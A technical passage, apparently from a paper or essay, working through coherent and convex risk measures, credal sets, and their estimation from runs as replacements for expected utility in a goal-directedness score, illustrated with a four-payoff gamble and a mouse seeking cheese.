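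The other half requires constructing the distributions, which we do here for finitely many outcomes. We call a payoff acceptable if its L is at least zero. The acceptable payoffs form a convex cone, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another acceptable payoff. The cone contains every payoff that is never negative. Subtracting slightly more than L(X) from X gives a payoff with a negative L, which lies just outside the cone, so some flat surface through the origin separates it from the cone.

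Such a surface is defined by one weight per outcome. The weighted sum is at least zero for every acceptable payoff and negative for the lowered X. None of the weights can be negative, because the cone includes the payoff that gives 1 in a single outcome and 0 in the rest. Scaled to add up to one, the weights form a probability distribution P. Every payoff Y has an expected value of at least L(Y) under P, because Y − L(Y) is acceptable. The expected value of X is barely above L(X), and shrinking this gap to zero gives, in the limit, a distribution under which it is exactly L(X).

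So anyone who picks a coherent functional also picks a credal set, even if they don't intend to. Pelessoni and Vicig point out that the set can consist of estimates of each payoff's expected value instead of full distributions over outcomes. An evaluator with several simulators can therefore score each policy by its lowest average utility across the simulators.

### Penalties in place of a sharp boundary

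A credal set treats a distribution as either admissible or not, which is awkward when some models are merely less plausible than others. Convex risk measures allow for degrees. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit three independent proposals from around 2000 to 2002, one of them by Föllmer and Alexander Schied. These measures keep monotonicity and translation invariance but replace the other two financial axioms with convexity. For a value V, with higher being better, convexity means that a blend of two payoffs is worth at least the same blend of their values. Such a functional typically has the form

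V(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + α(Q) }

where α(Q) is a penalty that is larger for models the evaluator takes less seriously. If α is zero inside K and infinite outside, V is simply the lower prevision for K.

Föllmer and Weber prefer the convex class for banks because a coherent measure that accepts a position also accepts a million times that position. In *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, Pelessoni and Vicig add the requirement that the smallest penalty be zero. Otherwise a payoff of zero would have a nonzero value, which they call "at least weird". If that value were positive, a person who used it as a buying price would pay it and receive nothing, which is a sure loss.

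### One gamble under six functionals

Suppose a policy gives a utility of 0, 4, 6 or 10, each with probability 1/4 under a reference distribution P. Its expected utility is 5 and its worst case is 0.

An evaluator who only partly trusts P can give the expectation under P a weight of 80% and the worst outcome a weight of 20%. With an expectation of 5 and a worst outcome of 0, this gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. This is the contamination functional, and its credal set contains every mixture of 80% P with 20% of any other distribution. It is coherent because, as Miranda notes, every weighted average of coherent lower previsions is coherent.

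Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level a is the average utility in the worst fraction a of cases. At level 0.5, that is the average of 0 and 4, or 2. Föllmer and Weber describe its credal set as the distributions that make no outcome more than 1/a times as likely as P does. Here each payoff can have a probability of at most one half, so the worst distribution puts half on 0 and half on 4. CVaR is also called average value at risk or expected shortfall, and the meaning of its level varies. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2021) defines the level as the fraction left out, so expected shortfall at 0.975 is an average over the worst 2.5% of cases.

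The entropic risk measure is convex but not coherent. In reward form it is

V(X) = −(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θX)]

and its penalty is 1/θ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. With θ = 0.5 the gamble is worth about 2.42. The minimising distribution gives the payoff of 0 a probability of 0.84. Under that distribution the expected utility is only 0.76, and the penalty for moving so far from P adds 1.66. As θ approaches zero the value approaches the mean, and as θ grows it approaches the worst case.

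A Choquet integral replaces probabilities with weights v(A) that need not add up. To compute one, sort the payoffs and multiply each step up by the weight of the event that the payoff reaches it. For this gamble the integral is

4·v(X ≥ 4) + 2·v(X ≥ 6) + 4·v(X ≥ 10)

Weighting the increments 4, 2 and 4 by the probabilities of reaching them, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, gives the expectation, 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. A distortion functional first transforms the probabilities with a curve. Squaring them, for example, gives 4 × 9/16 + 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/16 = 3, which is also the average of the worse of two independent draws. CVaR and the contamination functional are also distortion functionals, with different curves.

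| Functional | Value | Value with all payoffs doubled | What the evaluator has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 5 | 10 | One distribution |
| 20% contamination | 4 | 8 | A distribution, a degree of distrust and a list of outcomes |
| Squared probabilities | 3 | 6 | A distribution and a curve |
| Entropic, θ = 0.5 | 2.42 | 2.73 | A distribution, θ and a unit of utility |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 2 | 4 | A distribution and a level |
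| Worst case | 0 | 0 | A list of outcomes |

The values of some functionals depend on which outcomes the evaluator lists. Suppose the evaluator adds a disaster with a utility of −100, to which P assigns zero probability. The worst case falls to −100 and the contamination value to −16, but CVaR and the entropic value do not change, because every distribution they admit also assigns the disaster zero probability. CVaR therefore protects poorly against a reference model that omits a possible outcome. The contamination functional does protect against this, but its value then depends on how bad an outcome the evaluator imagines.

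### Payoffs that rise and fall together

Two payoffs are comonotonic if one never rises from one outcome to another while the other falls, so they don't hedge each other. Suppose a second payoff is 0, 0, 0 and 8 in the gamble's four outcomes. Its CVaR at 0.5 is 0, and the sum of the two payoffs has a CVaR of 2, which is the total of their separate CVaRs. If the second payoff is instead 10, 6, 4 and 0, it hedges the first. Each payoff then has a CVaR of 2, but their sum is 10 in every outcome and so has a CVaR of 10.

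Comonotonic additivity requires the value of a sum of comonotonic payoffs to equal the sum of their values. David Schmeidler showed in 1986 that the coherent functionals that satisfy it are exactly the Choquet integrals whose weights v satisfy v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. The weights of a distortion functional in reward form satisfy this inequality if the distortion curve is convex, as p² is.

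Many reasonable credal sets don't satisfy the requirement. For example, a credal set might consist of two models of an environment, one that predicts a middling result for certain and another that gives the worst and best results equal probability. A utility of 0, 1 or 2 for the worst, middling and best results has an expected value of 1 under both models, so its lower prevision is 1. This utility is the sum of two payoffs, one point for a result that is at least middling and another point for the best result. Their lower previsions are 1/2 and 0, because the second model gives the lower expected value for the first payoff and the first model gives it for the second. Neither payoff falls as the result improves, so comonotonic additivity would require the utility's lower prevision to be 1/2 instead of 1.

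A Choquet integral may therefore not reproduce the result for an evaluator who starts from rival models. Its practical advantage is that it needs only a sorted list of payoffs and their weights, with no search over distributions.

### The unit of utility

Doubling every payoff doubles every value in the table except the entropic one, which rises only from 2.42 to 2.73. The entropic value of any multiple of this gamble cannot exceed (1/θ) log 4, or about 2.77, because the payoff of 0 keeps its probability of 1/4 however large the other payoffs become.

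The effect is sensible for a bank, since losing twice as much money may be more than twice as bad. It causes trouble for an evaluator whose utilities have no natural unit, because changing the unit can change the rankings. With θ = 0.5, a certain utility of 3 ranks above the gamble, which is worth 2.42. If the evaluator records the same utilities in a unit twice as large, the certain utility becomes 1.5 and the gamble's payoffs become 0, 2, 3 and 5. The gamble is now worth 1.74, so it ranks higher. To prevent this, the evaluator must double θ whenever the unit doubles, and readers could not interpret a published score that used the entropic functional without knowing both θ and the unit.

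With a coherent functional in place of expectation, MEG remains invariant to the unit of utility, because changing the unit scales every value by the same factor. Reversing the sign of utility can now change the result, however, because L(−X) equals −U(X), not −L(X), so a cautious pursuer of cheese and a cautious avoider are no longer mirror images.

The entropic functional also gives different values to raising the stakes and repeating the gamble. It is additive for independent payoffs, so playing the four-payoff gamble twice independently is worth 4.84, while playing it once for double stakes is worth 2.73. An evaluator may want this difference if the system seems to become more careful as the stakes rise. The utility then needs a meaningful unit, such as seconds or money.

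### How value at risk can lead to sure loss

Value at risk is older and simpler than CVaR. In reward form, the value at risk at level a is the highest utility u for which the policy's probability of getting less than u is at most a. The four-payoff gamble yields less than 6 exactly half the time, so its value at risk at level 0.5 is 6, which is more than its mean.

Value at risk also fails the weakest of the consistency conditions. Pelessoni and Vicig consider a set of mutually exclusive outcomes and one bet per outcome, each of which loses 1 if its own outcome occurs. With ten equally likely outcomes, each bet loses with probability 0.1, so its value at risk at level 0.1 is zero. Someone who relied on this figure would take on each bet for any payment above zero. If they took on all ten for 0.01 each, they would collect 0.1 and be certain to lose 1, because exactly one of the outcomes must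 occur.

In this construction, sure loss occurs exactly when the level is at least the probability of the most likely outcome. More generally, with m outcomes, value at risk avoids sure loss if the level is below 1/m. Lowering the level therefore makes the measure more prudent and more consistent, but it doesn't make it coherent. In another of their examples, one bet loses 2 with probability 0.02 and another loses 1 with probability 0.04, never both at once. At the 5% level, value at risk is 0 for each bet but 1 for the two together.

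### Six axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, proposed axioms for measuring a robot's risk. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause, and they ask how the deposit should depend on those costs. Their axioms are the four of Artzner and colleagues, plus comonotonic additivity and law invariance. Law invariance means that two costs with the same probability distribution require the same deposit. The functionals that satisfy all six axioms are the coherent distortion functionals, each of which is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. A goal-directedness score serves a different purpose from a deposit, so the axioms need to be tested again for that use.

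Monotonicity is indispensable. If one policy does at least as well as another in every outcome, no sensible model of an agent pursuing the goal can value it less. A popular rule in robotics, the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance, violates this. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose equally likely costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with one whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The rule gives 3.75 for the first controller and 3.44 for the second, and so recommends the controller that is never cheaper. An evaluator who used this rule would mark a system down for choosing the better controller. (Majumdar and Pavone write that the rule satisfies only law invariance, but it is translation invariant too, because adding a constant to a cost doesn't change its variance.)

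The score should also be translation invariant, since the zero point of a utility is arbitrary, and by default it should be positively homogeneous. Majumdar and Pavone justify positive homogeneity by treating rescaling as a change of currency, and their argument is stronger for utilities, which usually have no natural unit. Positive homogeneity doesn't suit an agent whose caution depends on the size of the stakes.

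Subadditivity is harder to judge. Majumdar and Pavone defend it as a reward for diversification, since one robot can make up for another's failure. They doubt that it applies to a humanoid robot whose objective adds a penalty for leaning to a penalty for looking away from a target, because the robot can't do one task without the other. The same doubt arises when a system's utility is a sum of several aims. The evaluator should then add up the aims before applying the functional, and the functional's values for the separate aims have no particular meaning.

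A better reason to require subadditivity in a goal-directedness score is that, in reward form and together with homogeneity, it gives credit for hedging against ambiguity. For example, the mouse's coin toss between left and right had a lower prevision of 0.5, although the two directions had only 0.3 and 0.2. Fadina and colleagues derive subadditivity from a similar idea. They assume that the risk of a loss under a blend of two disagreeing models should never be lower than the average of its risks under each model, and that the two should be equal for a bet on an event to which both models give the same probability. Together with monotonicity, translation invariance, comonotonic additivity and law invariance within each model, these assumptions imply subadditivity.

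Value at risk ignores the size of rare failures. Majumdar and Pavone give two cost distributions, each with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first has costs of 1, 2 and 3, and the second has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion. Value at risk at level 0.3 ranks the second as better because 1.99 is less than 2, while CVaR ranks the first as better. Chance constraints, which cap the probability of failure and are common in robotics, are closely related to value at risk and also ignore how bad a failure is. A goal-directedness score built on value at risk or chance constraints would rate a system that risked the ten-billion cost as good at pursuing low costs.

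Comonotonic additivity is optional, because it excludes some legitimate credal sets. Law invariance is a mistake when the probabilities are in doubt. If each colour in Ellsberg's urn has a reference probability of one third, bets on red and blue have the same distribution, so a law-invariant functional must value them equally. Their lower previsions are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, because only the probability of red is known. An evaluator facing ambiguity thus has least reason to accept the two properties that distinguish Majumdar and Pavone's class from other coherent functionals. Majumdar and Pavone regard law invariance as applicable to any robot, which is plausible as long as the robot's distribution of costs is given.

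### Aversion to chance and doubt about probabilities

CVaR at 0.5 gave the four-payoff gamble a value of 2, which can be interpreted in two ways. The agent may know that each payoff has a probability of 1/4 and care only about the worse half of the outcomes. Or it may care about the average over all outcomes, but think any payoff could be up to twice as likely as the reference distribution indicates, and use the lowest average this allows. The arithmetic is the same, but the level measures the agent's risk aversion in the first case and the possible error in the reference distribution in the second.

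A coin toss can show whether CVaR expresses a dislike of chance or only doubt about the gamble's four probabilities. An agent that values the gamble at its CVaR of 2 is indifferent between it and a certain utility of 2. A fair coin is then tossed, and on heads a utility of 10 replaces whichever option the agent holds. If CVaR expresses a dislike of chance, it applies to the coin as well. The certain option becomes 2 or 10 with equal probability and is still worth 2, but the gamble is now worth 5, because its worst half consists of 0, 4, 6 and 10 in equal parts. If CVaR expresses only doubt about the four probabilities, the coin is ordinary chance and both options are worth 6, the average of 2 and 10.

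The agent that dislikes chance therefore violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, under which a person who is indifferent between two options stays indifferent if a coin toss may replace either one with the same third option. Because every probability is known, the case for replacing expectation is much weaker here than in Ellsberg's urn, where the probabilities are missing. An evaluator can usually model a dislike of chance by changing the utility function instead. For example, the entropic functional with a trusted P ranks gambles exactly as expected utility does with the utility function −exp(−θX).

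Föllmer and Weber describe a decision theory in which the curvature of the utility function represents aversion to chance and the convexity of the risk measure represents aversion to uncertainty about the model. For an evaluator, this suggests determining the utility function first, using gambles with known odds, and then applying the functional only to what remains unknown. If the utility function already includes aversion to chance, applying CVaR to all the variation in utility would count that aversion twice.

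In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) treat chance and uncertainty about the model separately for a learning agent. They put a probability distribution over models of the environment, take the expectation over chance within each model, and apply CVaR or a similar risk measure across the models. If 0, 4, 6 and 10 are equally likely outcomes in a single known model, their method values the policy at 5. If they are the policy's expected utilities in four equally credible models, CVaR at 0.5 values it at 2. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to taking the expectation under the worst allowed reweighting of the models, so it is a form of lower prevision. The evaluator has to supply a distribution over models, which requires more information than supplying only a set of them.

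An agent can also hold both attitudes at once. Fadina and colleagues define risk measures with two inputs, the payoff and the set of distributions, and one of their examples is the worst CVaR over the set. Suppose K is the 20% contamination set, in which every payoff of the gamble has probability at least 0.2. The worst member gives the payoff of 0 a probability of 0.4, which makes the CVaR at 0.5 only 0.8. An agent would value the gamble this low only if it were both pessimistic about its luck and doubtful of the odds, so an evaluator should have evidence of both before using this figure.

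Fadina and colleagues also prove that a risk assessment must take the worst case over a set of distributions if enlarging the set never lowers the assessed risk, and if a payoff that is no riskier than another under every distribution in the set is no riskier overall. They question the first condition, because a risk manager who learns of a new, reassuring model may reasonably want to lower the estimate, as averaging over models would allow. Under a worst-case rule, adding a reassuring model to the set changes nothing, and evidence can improve a policy's value only by removing distributions from the set.

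## Setting the credal set and estimating the score from runs

The lower prevision of a policy depends on which distributions the credal set contains. Including one far-fetched distribution can lower the value, and leaving out the true one can make it too high. An evaluator therefore has to justify the size of the set and then, usually, estimate the values from a limited number of runs.

### Intervals and contamination

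The simplest credal set gives each outcome a lower and an upper probability, such as 0.3 and 0.8 for the cheese. If each payoff in the earlier gamble, which pays 0, 4, 6 or 10, has a probability between 0.15 and 0.35, the worst distribution gives 0.35 to each of the two lowest payoffs and 0.15 to each of the two highest, for an expected utility of 3.8. The size parameter is the width of the intervals, which someone can justify if they have seen the frequencies vary that much across comparable settings.

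Contamination mixes a reference distribution with a share ε of any other distribution. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, interpret ε as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. They note that nobody can estimate ε from the original data alone, because those data don't show how later conditions will differ, so they choose it by validation. For a house-price model trained in eastern California and tested further west, they tuned ε on held-out blocks of the eastern region. An evaluator could similarly hold out some environments and choose the smallest ε for which the predicted lower values remain valid there. This works only if the held-out environments differ from the rest about as much as the future ones will.

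If the utility has no lower limit, any ε above zero makes the value minus infinity. Chen and colleagues avoid this by confining the contamination to a region that provably contains most of the reference probability, and bounding the rest separately. Proving how much the region contains requires setting aside some runs for the purpose. By their formula, the largest share of the probability that 200 runs can certify with 95% confidence is about 90%, and certifying a 95% share takes about 740 runs.

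### Balls around a reference distribution

A ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the reference. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give any event, so a radius of 0.2 means no event's probability differs from the reference by more than 20 percentage points. For the gamble, the worst distribution in this ball moves a probability of 0.2 from the payoff of 10 to the payoff of 0, which leaves a value of 3.

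Chen and colleagues relate this ball to two other sets. Contamination adds bad outcomes, and gives 4 for the gamble at ε = 0.2. Trimming deletes the best 20% of outcomes, which is the same as CVaR at level 0.8, and gives 3.75. The total variation ball allows both at once, and its value is

(1 − ε)·(CVaR at level 1 − ε) + ε·(worst outcome) = 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 3

The Kullback–Leibler ball contains every Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ r, where P is the reference. Its lower prevision is the entropic value at risk, and it has a close link to the entropic risk measure. The entropic value V_θ(X) is the minimum of E_Q[X] + KL(Q ‖ P)/θ over all Q. For any Q inside the ball the penalty is at most r/θ, so V_θ(X) − r/θ can't exceed E_Q[X]. Every θ therefore gives a lower bound on the ball's value, and the best θ attains it:

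min { E_Q[X] : KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ r } = max over θ > 0 of { V_θ(X) − r/θ }

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives this identity with r written as −log α, where α is the risk level. For the gamble, θ = 0.5 gave an entropic value of 2.42, of which 1.66 was penalty. The worst distribution therefore has a divergence of 0.5 × 1.66 = 0.83, and subtracting the penalty leaves 0.76, the gamble's value for a ball of radius 0.83 (α = 0.44). A radius of 0.1 gives a much milder value of 3.40. Fixing r instead of θ also removes the entropic measure's dependence on the unit of utility, because the minimum over a fixed set scales with the payoffs.

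If Q is true, each run favours Q over P by KL(Q ‖ P) nats on average, so the radius can be chosen according to how many runs P has been checked against. At a divergence of 0.1, thirty runs would typically make Q about twenty times as likely as P. Someone who has checked P against thirty runs and found no clear misfit can therefore defend a radius of about 0.1, but would struggle to defend one of 0.01.

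### Regions from data

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build the set directly from observations. They keep every distribution p whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the best-fitting distribution's. With n observations and observed frequencies p̂, the condition becomes

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / n

The likelihood region is also a Kullback–Leibler ball, but with the two distributions in the opposite order, so it allows unseen outcomes a limited amount of probability. The ball of Hau and colleagues, like the entropic risk measure, ignores any outcome that has zero probability under the reference.

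For a single unknown probability, a standard approximation makes α = 0.15 correspond to roughly 95% confidence, so α is not an error rate. Suppose a mouse has found the cheese on the left on 11 days out of 20. The region at α = 0.15 then runs from 0.34 to 0.75, so going left has a lower prevision of 0.34, and the crumb, worth 0.4, is the better choice. If the mouse has instead found the cheese on the left on 110 days out of 200, the region runs from 0.48 to 0.62, and going left is better. An evaluator who models the mouse this way should count the days the mouse has seen, not the days in the evaluator's own records.

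A confidence region accounts only for sampling error and relies on the assumption that new situations resemble the old ones. Löhr and colleagues weaken this assumption by counting only observations similar to the current situation in n, so the set widens when the situation is unfamiliar. As they corrupted medical images more severely, accuracy fell and their sets grew, while those of rival methods barely changed. Another option is to contaminate the whole region. With ε = 0.1 and a worst outcome of zero, the lower prevision of 0.34 for going left becomes 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.31.

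| Set | Size parameter | Who can justify it | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Width, here 0.15 to 0.35 | Someone with frequencies from several settings | 3.8 |
| Contamination | ε = 0.2 | Someone who knows how often the source fails | 4 |
| Total variation ball | ε = 0.2 | Someone who can bound the error for every event | 3 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | r = 0.1 | Someone who has tested the reference on runs | 3.4 |
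| Likelihood region | α = 0.15, with 10 runs of each payoff | Anyone with relevant data | 3.9 |

### Too small and too large

If the set is too small to contain the true probabilities, the score can reward recklessness. Löhr and colleagues simulated a driver who could take a detour or a short route across three hazardous cells. About 27% of drives on the short route end in a crash. A planner that applied CVaR to the observed frequencies took the short route until the data contained a crash, because until then the frequencies had no bad tail to avoid. The planner with a credal set took the detour throughout. If the cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time, and five observations of a cell will show no crash with probability 0.59. An evaluator relying on such a crash-free record would give the careful driver a lower score for wasting time. With the same five observations,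 the likelihood region at α = 0.15 would still allow a crash probability of up to 32%.

At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution, and the value of each policy is its worst possible outcome. If every action could turn out equally badly, they all have the same value. A Boltzmann policy built on those values is uniformly random whatever β is, so MEG would be zero for every agent. A ball can give the worst-case value even when its radius looks small. For the four-payoff gamble, any Kullback–Leibler ball with a radius above log 4, or 1.39, includes the distribution that makes the payoff of 0 certain. In an inventory problem, Chen and colleagues found that radii of 5 and 10 gave practically the same results.

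Calibration offers a partial check on the credal set. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a set of predictions calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. He proves that if this holds within each group of events with the same utility, the total expected utility equals the total utility received. For intervals, the natural requirement is that the number of events lies between the sums of the lower and upper probabilities. If an evaluator gives a probability of 0.3 to 0.8 that the cheese is on the left in each of a hundred mazes, it should be on the left in 30 to 80 of them. This test can show that a set is too small but not that it is too large, because the interval from 0 to 1 always passes. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest set that passes on held-out runs, and to compute the score for a few larger sets as well.

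### Ten runs out of two hundred

The usual way to estimate CVaR at level a from n runs is to average the worst a·n of them. With 200 runs and a = 0.05, the estimate is the average of ten runs, and the other 190 are used only to identify those ten.

Suppose a policy fails with probability 0.02, earning nothing, and otherwise earns 10. Its mean is 9.8 and its CVaR at 0.05 is 6, because failures make up two fifths of the worst 5% of cases. In 200 runs there will be four failures on average, with a standard deviation of about two. Each failure lowers the estimated mean by 0.05 and the estimated CVaR by 1, so the standard error is about 0.1 for the mean and about 2 for the CVaR. The chance of at most one failure is 9%, which would give a CVaR estimate of 9 or 10, and the chance of eight or more is 5%, which would give 2 or less. Reducing the standard error of the CVaR to 0.5 would take about 3,200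 runs.

The factor of 20 between the two errors is 1/a, which is also the worst case in general. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove that the error in a distortion functional is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true return distributions, which is the average gap between matching quantiles. For CVaR at level a, the constant is 1/a. If the quantiles are off by 0.2 on average, the mean is off by at most 0.2, but CVaR can be off by 2 at level 0.1 and by 0.8 at level 0.25. The worst case occurs when the whole error lies in the tail. If all the quantiles are too high by the same amount, CVaR is too high by only that amount.

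Marthe and colleagues tested the bound on a chain of up to 70 random rewards, approximating the distribution of the total reward with 1,000 points. The CVaR errors grew with the square of the chain's length, as predicted, but the bound overstated them by a constant factor. For exponential utility, the bound's constant grows exponentially with the range of the returns, so an entropic value estimated from runs with widely spread utilities may be especially inaccurate.

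Estimated CVaR also tends to be slightly too high, because a small number of runs seldom includes the lowest utilities in the tail. This makes a policy look safer than it is. For a utility spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true CVaR at 0.05 is 0.025. The average estimate is 0.027 from 200 runs and 0.048 from 20 runs, where the estimate is the utility of the worst run.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

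A minimum over models errs in the opposite direction. Suppose the four-payoff gamble has an expected utility of 5 in each of an evaluator's ten simulators, so its lower prevision is 5. With about 50 runs in each simulator, each average has a standard error of 0.5. The lowest of the ten averages has an expected value of only 4.23, because the minimum selects the average with the most negative sampling error. If another policy earned exactly 4.5 in every run, the evaluator would probably conclude that it has the higher lower prevision, although the gamble is better in all ten simulators.

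*Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling* (Troffaes, 2018) proves that the minimum of unbiased estimates is never too high on average, because it is at most the estimate for the truly worst model. *Monte Carlo Estimation for Imprecise Probabilities* (Decadt, de Cooman and De Bock, 2019) shows that sampling more models separately can make the bias worse, even though it seems to cover the credal set better. With a hundred identical simulators instead of ten, the expected minimum in the example falls to 3.75.

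The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of runs per model, n, grows. Correlating the errors across models also reduces it and takes less computation. Troffaes recommends using the same random seed for every model, so that a lucky draw raises all the averages at once and has less effect on which is lowest. Alternatively, an evaluator can use importance sampling, which means sampling from one distribution and reweighting the runs to represent the others. This works badly if a few runs have most of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, falls as the weight becomes more concentrated. CVaR at 0.05 gives ten of the 200 runs a weight of 20 and the rest a weight of zero, so its effective sample size is 40,000/4,000 = 10.

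Troffaes also shows how to gauge how large the bias might be. The evaluator uses one batch of runs to find the model with the lowest estimated value, then estimates that model's value again from an independent batch. This second estimate is never too low on average, because no model's true value is below the minimum. For the ten identical simulators it averages 5, compared with 4.23 for the ordinary estimate. Repeating both calculations gives a confidence interval for the lower prevision, and a wide gap between the two estimates suggests that the apparent ambiguity may be mostly noise.

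### Rewarding an honest CVaR

An evaluator might ask the system or its developer to report a CVaR, and reward accuracy, instead of estimating it from runs. A functional is elicitable if some scoring rule makes the true value the unique best report on average. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, uses the mean as the basic example, because reporting it minimizes expected squared error. Value at risk is also elicitable if the quantile is unique, but CVaR is not.

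*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) attributes the proof to the statistician Tilmann Gneiting. If one report is the best for each of two distributions, it must also be the best when a coin toss decides between them, because the expected score is then the average of the two expected scores. So if an elicitable functional gives two distributions the same value, it must give any mixture of them that value. CVaR fails this condition. At level 0.5, a guaranteed utility of 2 and the four-payoff gamble both have a CVaR of 2. If a fair coin decides between them, the worst half of the outcomes consists of 0 with probability 1/8 and 2 with probability 3/8, so the CVaR is 1.5.

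The problem disappears if the forecaster reports value at risk alongside CVaR. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of scoring rules for the pair. With v for the reported value at risk, c for the reported CVaR and x for the utility that occurs, one of them is

S(v, c, x) = (I − a)(v − x) + exp(c)·( c − v − 1 + I·(v − x)/a )

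where I is 1 if x ≤ v and 0 otherwise, and lower scores are better. For a given v, the expected score is smallest at c = v − E[I·(v − X)]/a, which is the CVaR when v is the true value at risk.

Such a rule also lets an evaluator compare two models of the tail on the same runs. Fissler and colleagues simulated 250 periods of returns whose mean changed each period. One method used the current mean, and a cruder one used only the long-run distribution. Traditional tests, which check whether a method's estimates are correct given the information it uses, tended to accept the crude method. Comparing average scores directly showed that the other method was better. An evaluator who needs a single coherent number that forecasters can report honestly could use an expectile, which Brehmer describes as coherent and elicitable. An expectile minimises squared error when shortfalls count more than surpluses.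 If shortfalls count three times as much, the four-payoff gamble is worth 3.33.

### Scoring a forecast that is a set

Asking an agent for its whole credal set is harder. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) call a scoring rule proper if reporting the forecaster's true set is at least as good as reporting any other, under every distribution in that set. They prove that the only proper rules give all forecasts the same score, so no rule can strictly reward honesty.

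For example, a forecaster who knows nothing about the chance of rain has the whole interval from 0 to 1 as a credal set, which includes certainty of rain and certainty of no rain. For honesty to be best under both, the report "0 to 1" must score at least as well as any other report, whether or not it rains. A forecaster who believes that the chance is exactly 0.6 would then do at least as well by reporting "0 to 1" as by reporting 0.6. The honest report can do equally well only if the two reports get the same score as each other when it rains and when it doesn't.

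Singh and colleagues avoid the result by having the person who will use the forecast give the forecaster a share of the utility from acting on it. This user announces in advance how the distributions in the reported set will be combined. If the user announces a single fixed rule, such as taking the minimum, honesty is never worse than lying, but some lies do equally well. They therefore have the user average the distributions using weights drawn at random, after the report, from a range that the forecaster knows. For a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.6 to 0.8, shifting either end of the interval would worsen some of the decisions the user might make, so only the honest report is best. The proof assumes that the forecaster judges its own prospects by the announced weights. An agent that always looks at the worst case may not do so, which limits the method's use for testing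 whether an agent is averse to ambiguity.

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, propose a more practical score that doesn't guarantee honest reporting. It adds the distance from the true outcome to the nearest distribution in the set and a penalty for imprecision, weighted by λ. Lower totals are better. Suppose one forecaster reports a 0.5 to 0.7 chance of rain and another reports 0.6. If it rains, the interval scores 0.36 + 0.14λ and the precise forecast scores 0.51. If it stays dry, they score 0.69 + 0.14λ and 0.92. At λ = 1 the interval wins in both cases, and at λ = 2 it loses in both. The user chooses λ, so the user's preference for precision can decide which forecaster scores better regardless of the weather.

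## Recomputing the score for a single decision

MEG compares an agent's behaviour with the most random policy at each level of expected utility. A version for ambiguity therefore needs a lower prevision for every policy, including random ones. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG only for expected utility, and no published paper appears to have extended it to lower previsions, so the derivation and scores below are new.

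The calculation uses the mouse that can't see the cheese. Going left finds the cheese with probability p, going right finds it with probability 1 − p, and taking the crumb guarantees a payoff of 0.4. The evidence shows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.8. The mouse learns nothing before it moves, so its policy consists of three probabilities, one per action, and its score can't exceed log 3, or about 1.10 nats.

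### Two places to take the minimum

An evaluator can take the worst case separately for each action and then average over the policy, or average first and take the worst case once:

Per action: V(π) = Σ π(d) · min { E_P[X | d] : P in K }

Per policy: V(π) = min { Σ π(d) · E_P[X | d] : P in K }

The two minimums agree for any policy that always takes the same action. For a random policy, the per-policy minimum is at least as high as the other, because it uses a single distribution for the whole mixture of actions instead of the worst distribution for each action.

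| Policy | Expected utility at p = 0.55 | Per-action minimum | Per-policy minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always right | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always the crumb | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fair coin between left and right | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Each action with probability 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The coin toss is worth 0.5 at every p. It scores higher than all three fixed actions under the per-policy minimum, but lower than two of them under the per-action minimum.

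The per-action figure of 0.25 uses p = 0.3 for heads and p = 0.8 for tails, so no single p produces it. If going left succeeds 30% of the time and going right 20% of the time, then half the time there is no cheese in the maze, which contradicts the description of the problem. The per-action minimum in effect replaces K with a larger set in which the two directions have unrelated chances of success.

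Engineers have studied the same choice in robust Markov decision processes, models of repeated decisions with uncertain transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls an uncertainty set sa-rectangular if the worst case can differ freely between actions in the same state, and s-rectangular if it can differ freely only between states. In the sa-rectangular case, the sum and the minimum can be swapped, and some fixed action is always best. In the s-rectangular case, the best policy may have to be random. In one of his examples, which is close to the mouse's maze, one action reaches a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p is either 0 or 1. The best policy that doesn't learn from earlier rounds is to choose between the two actions with a fair coin toss.

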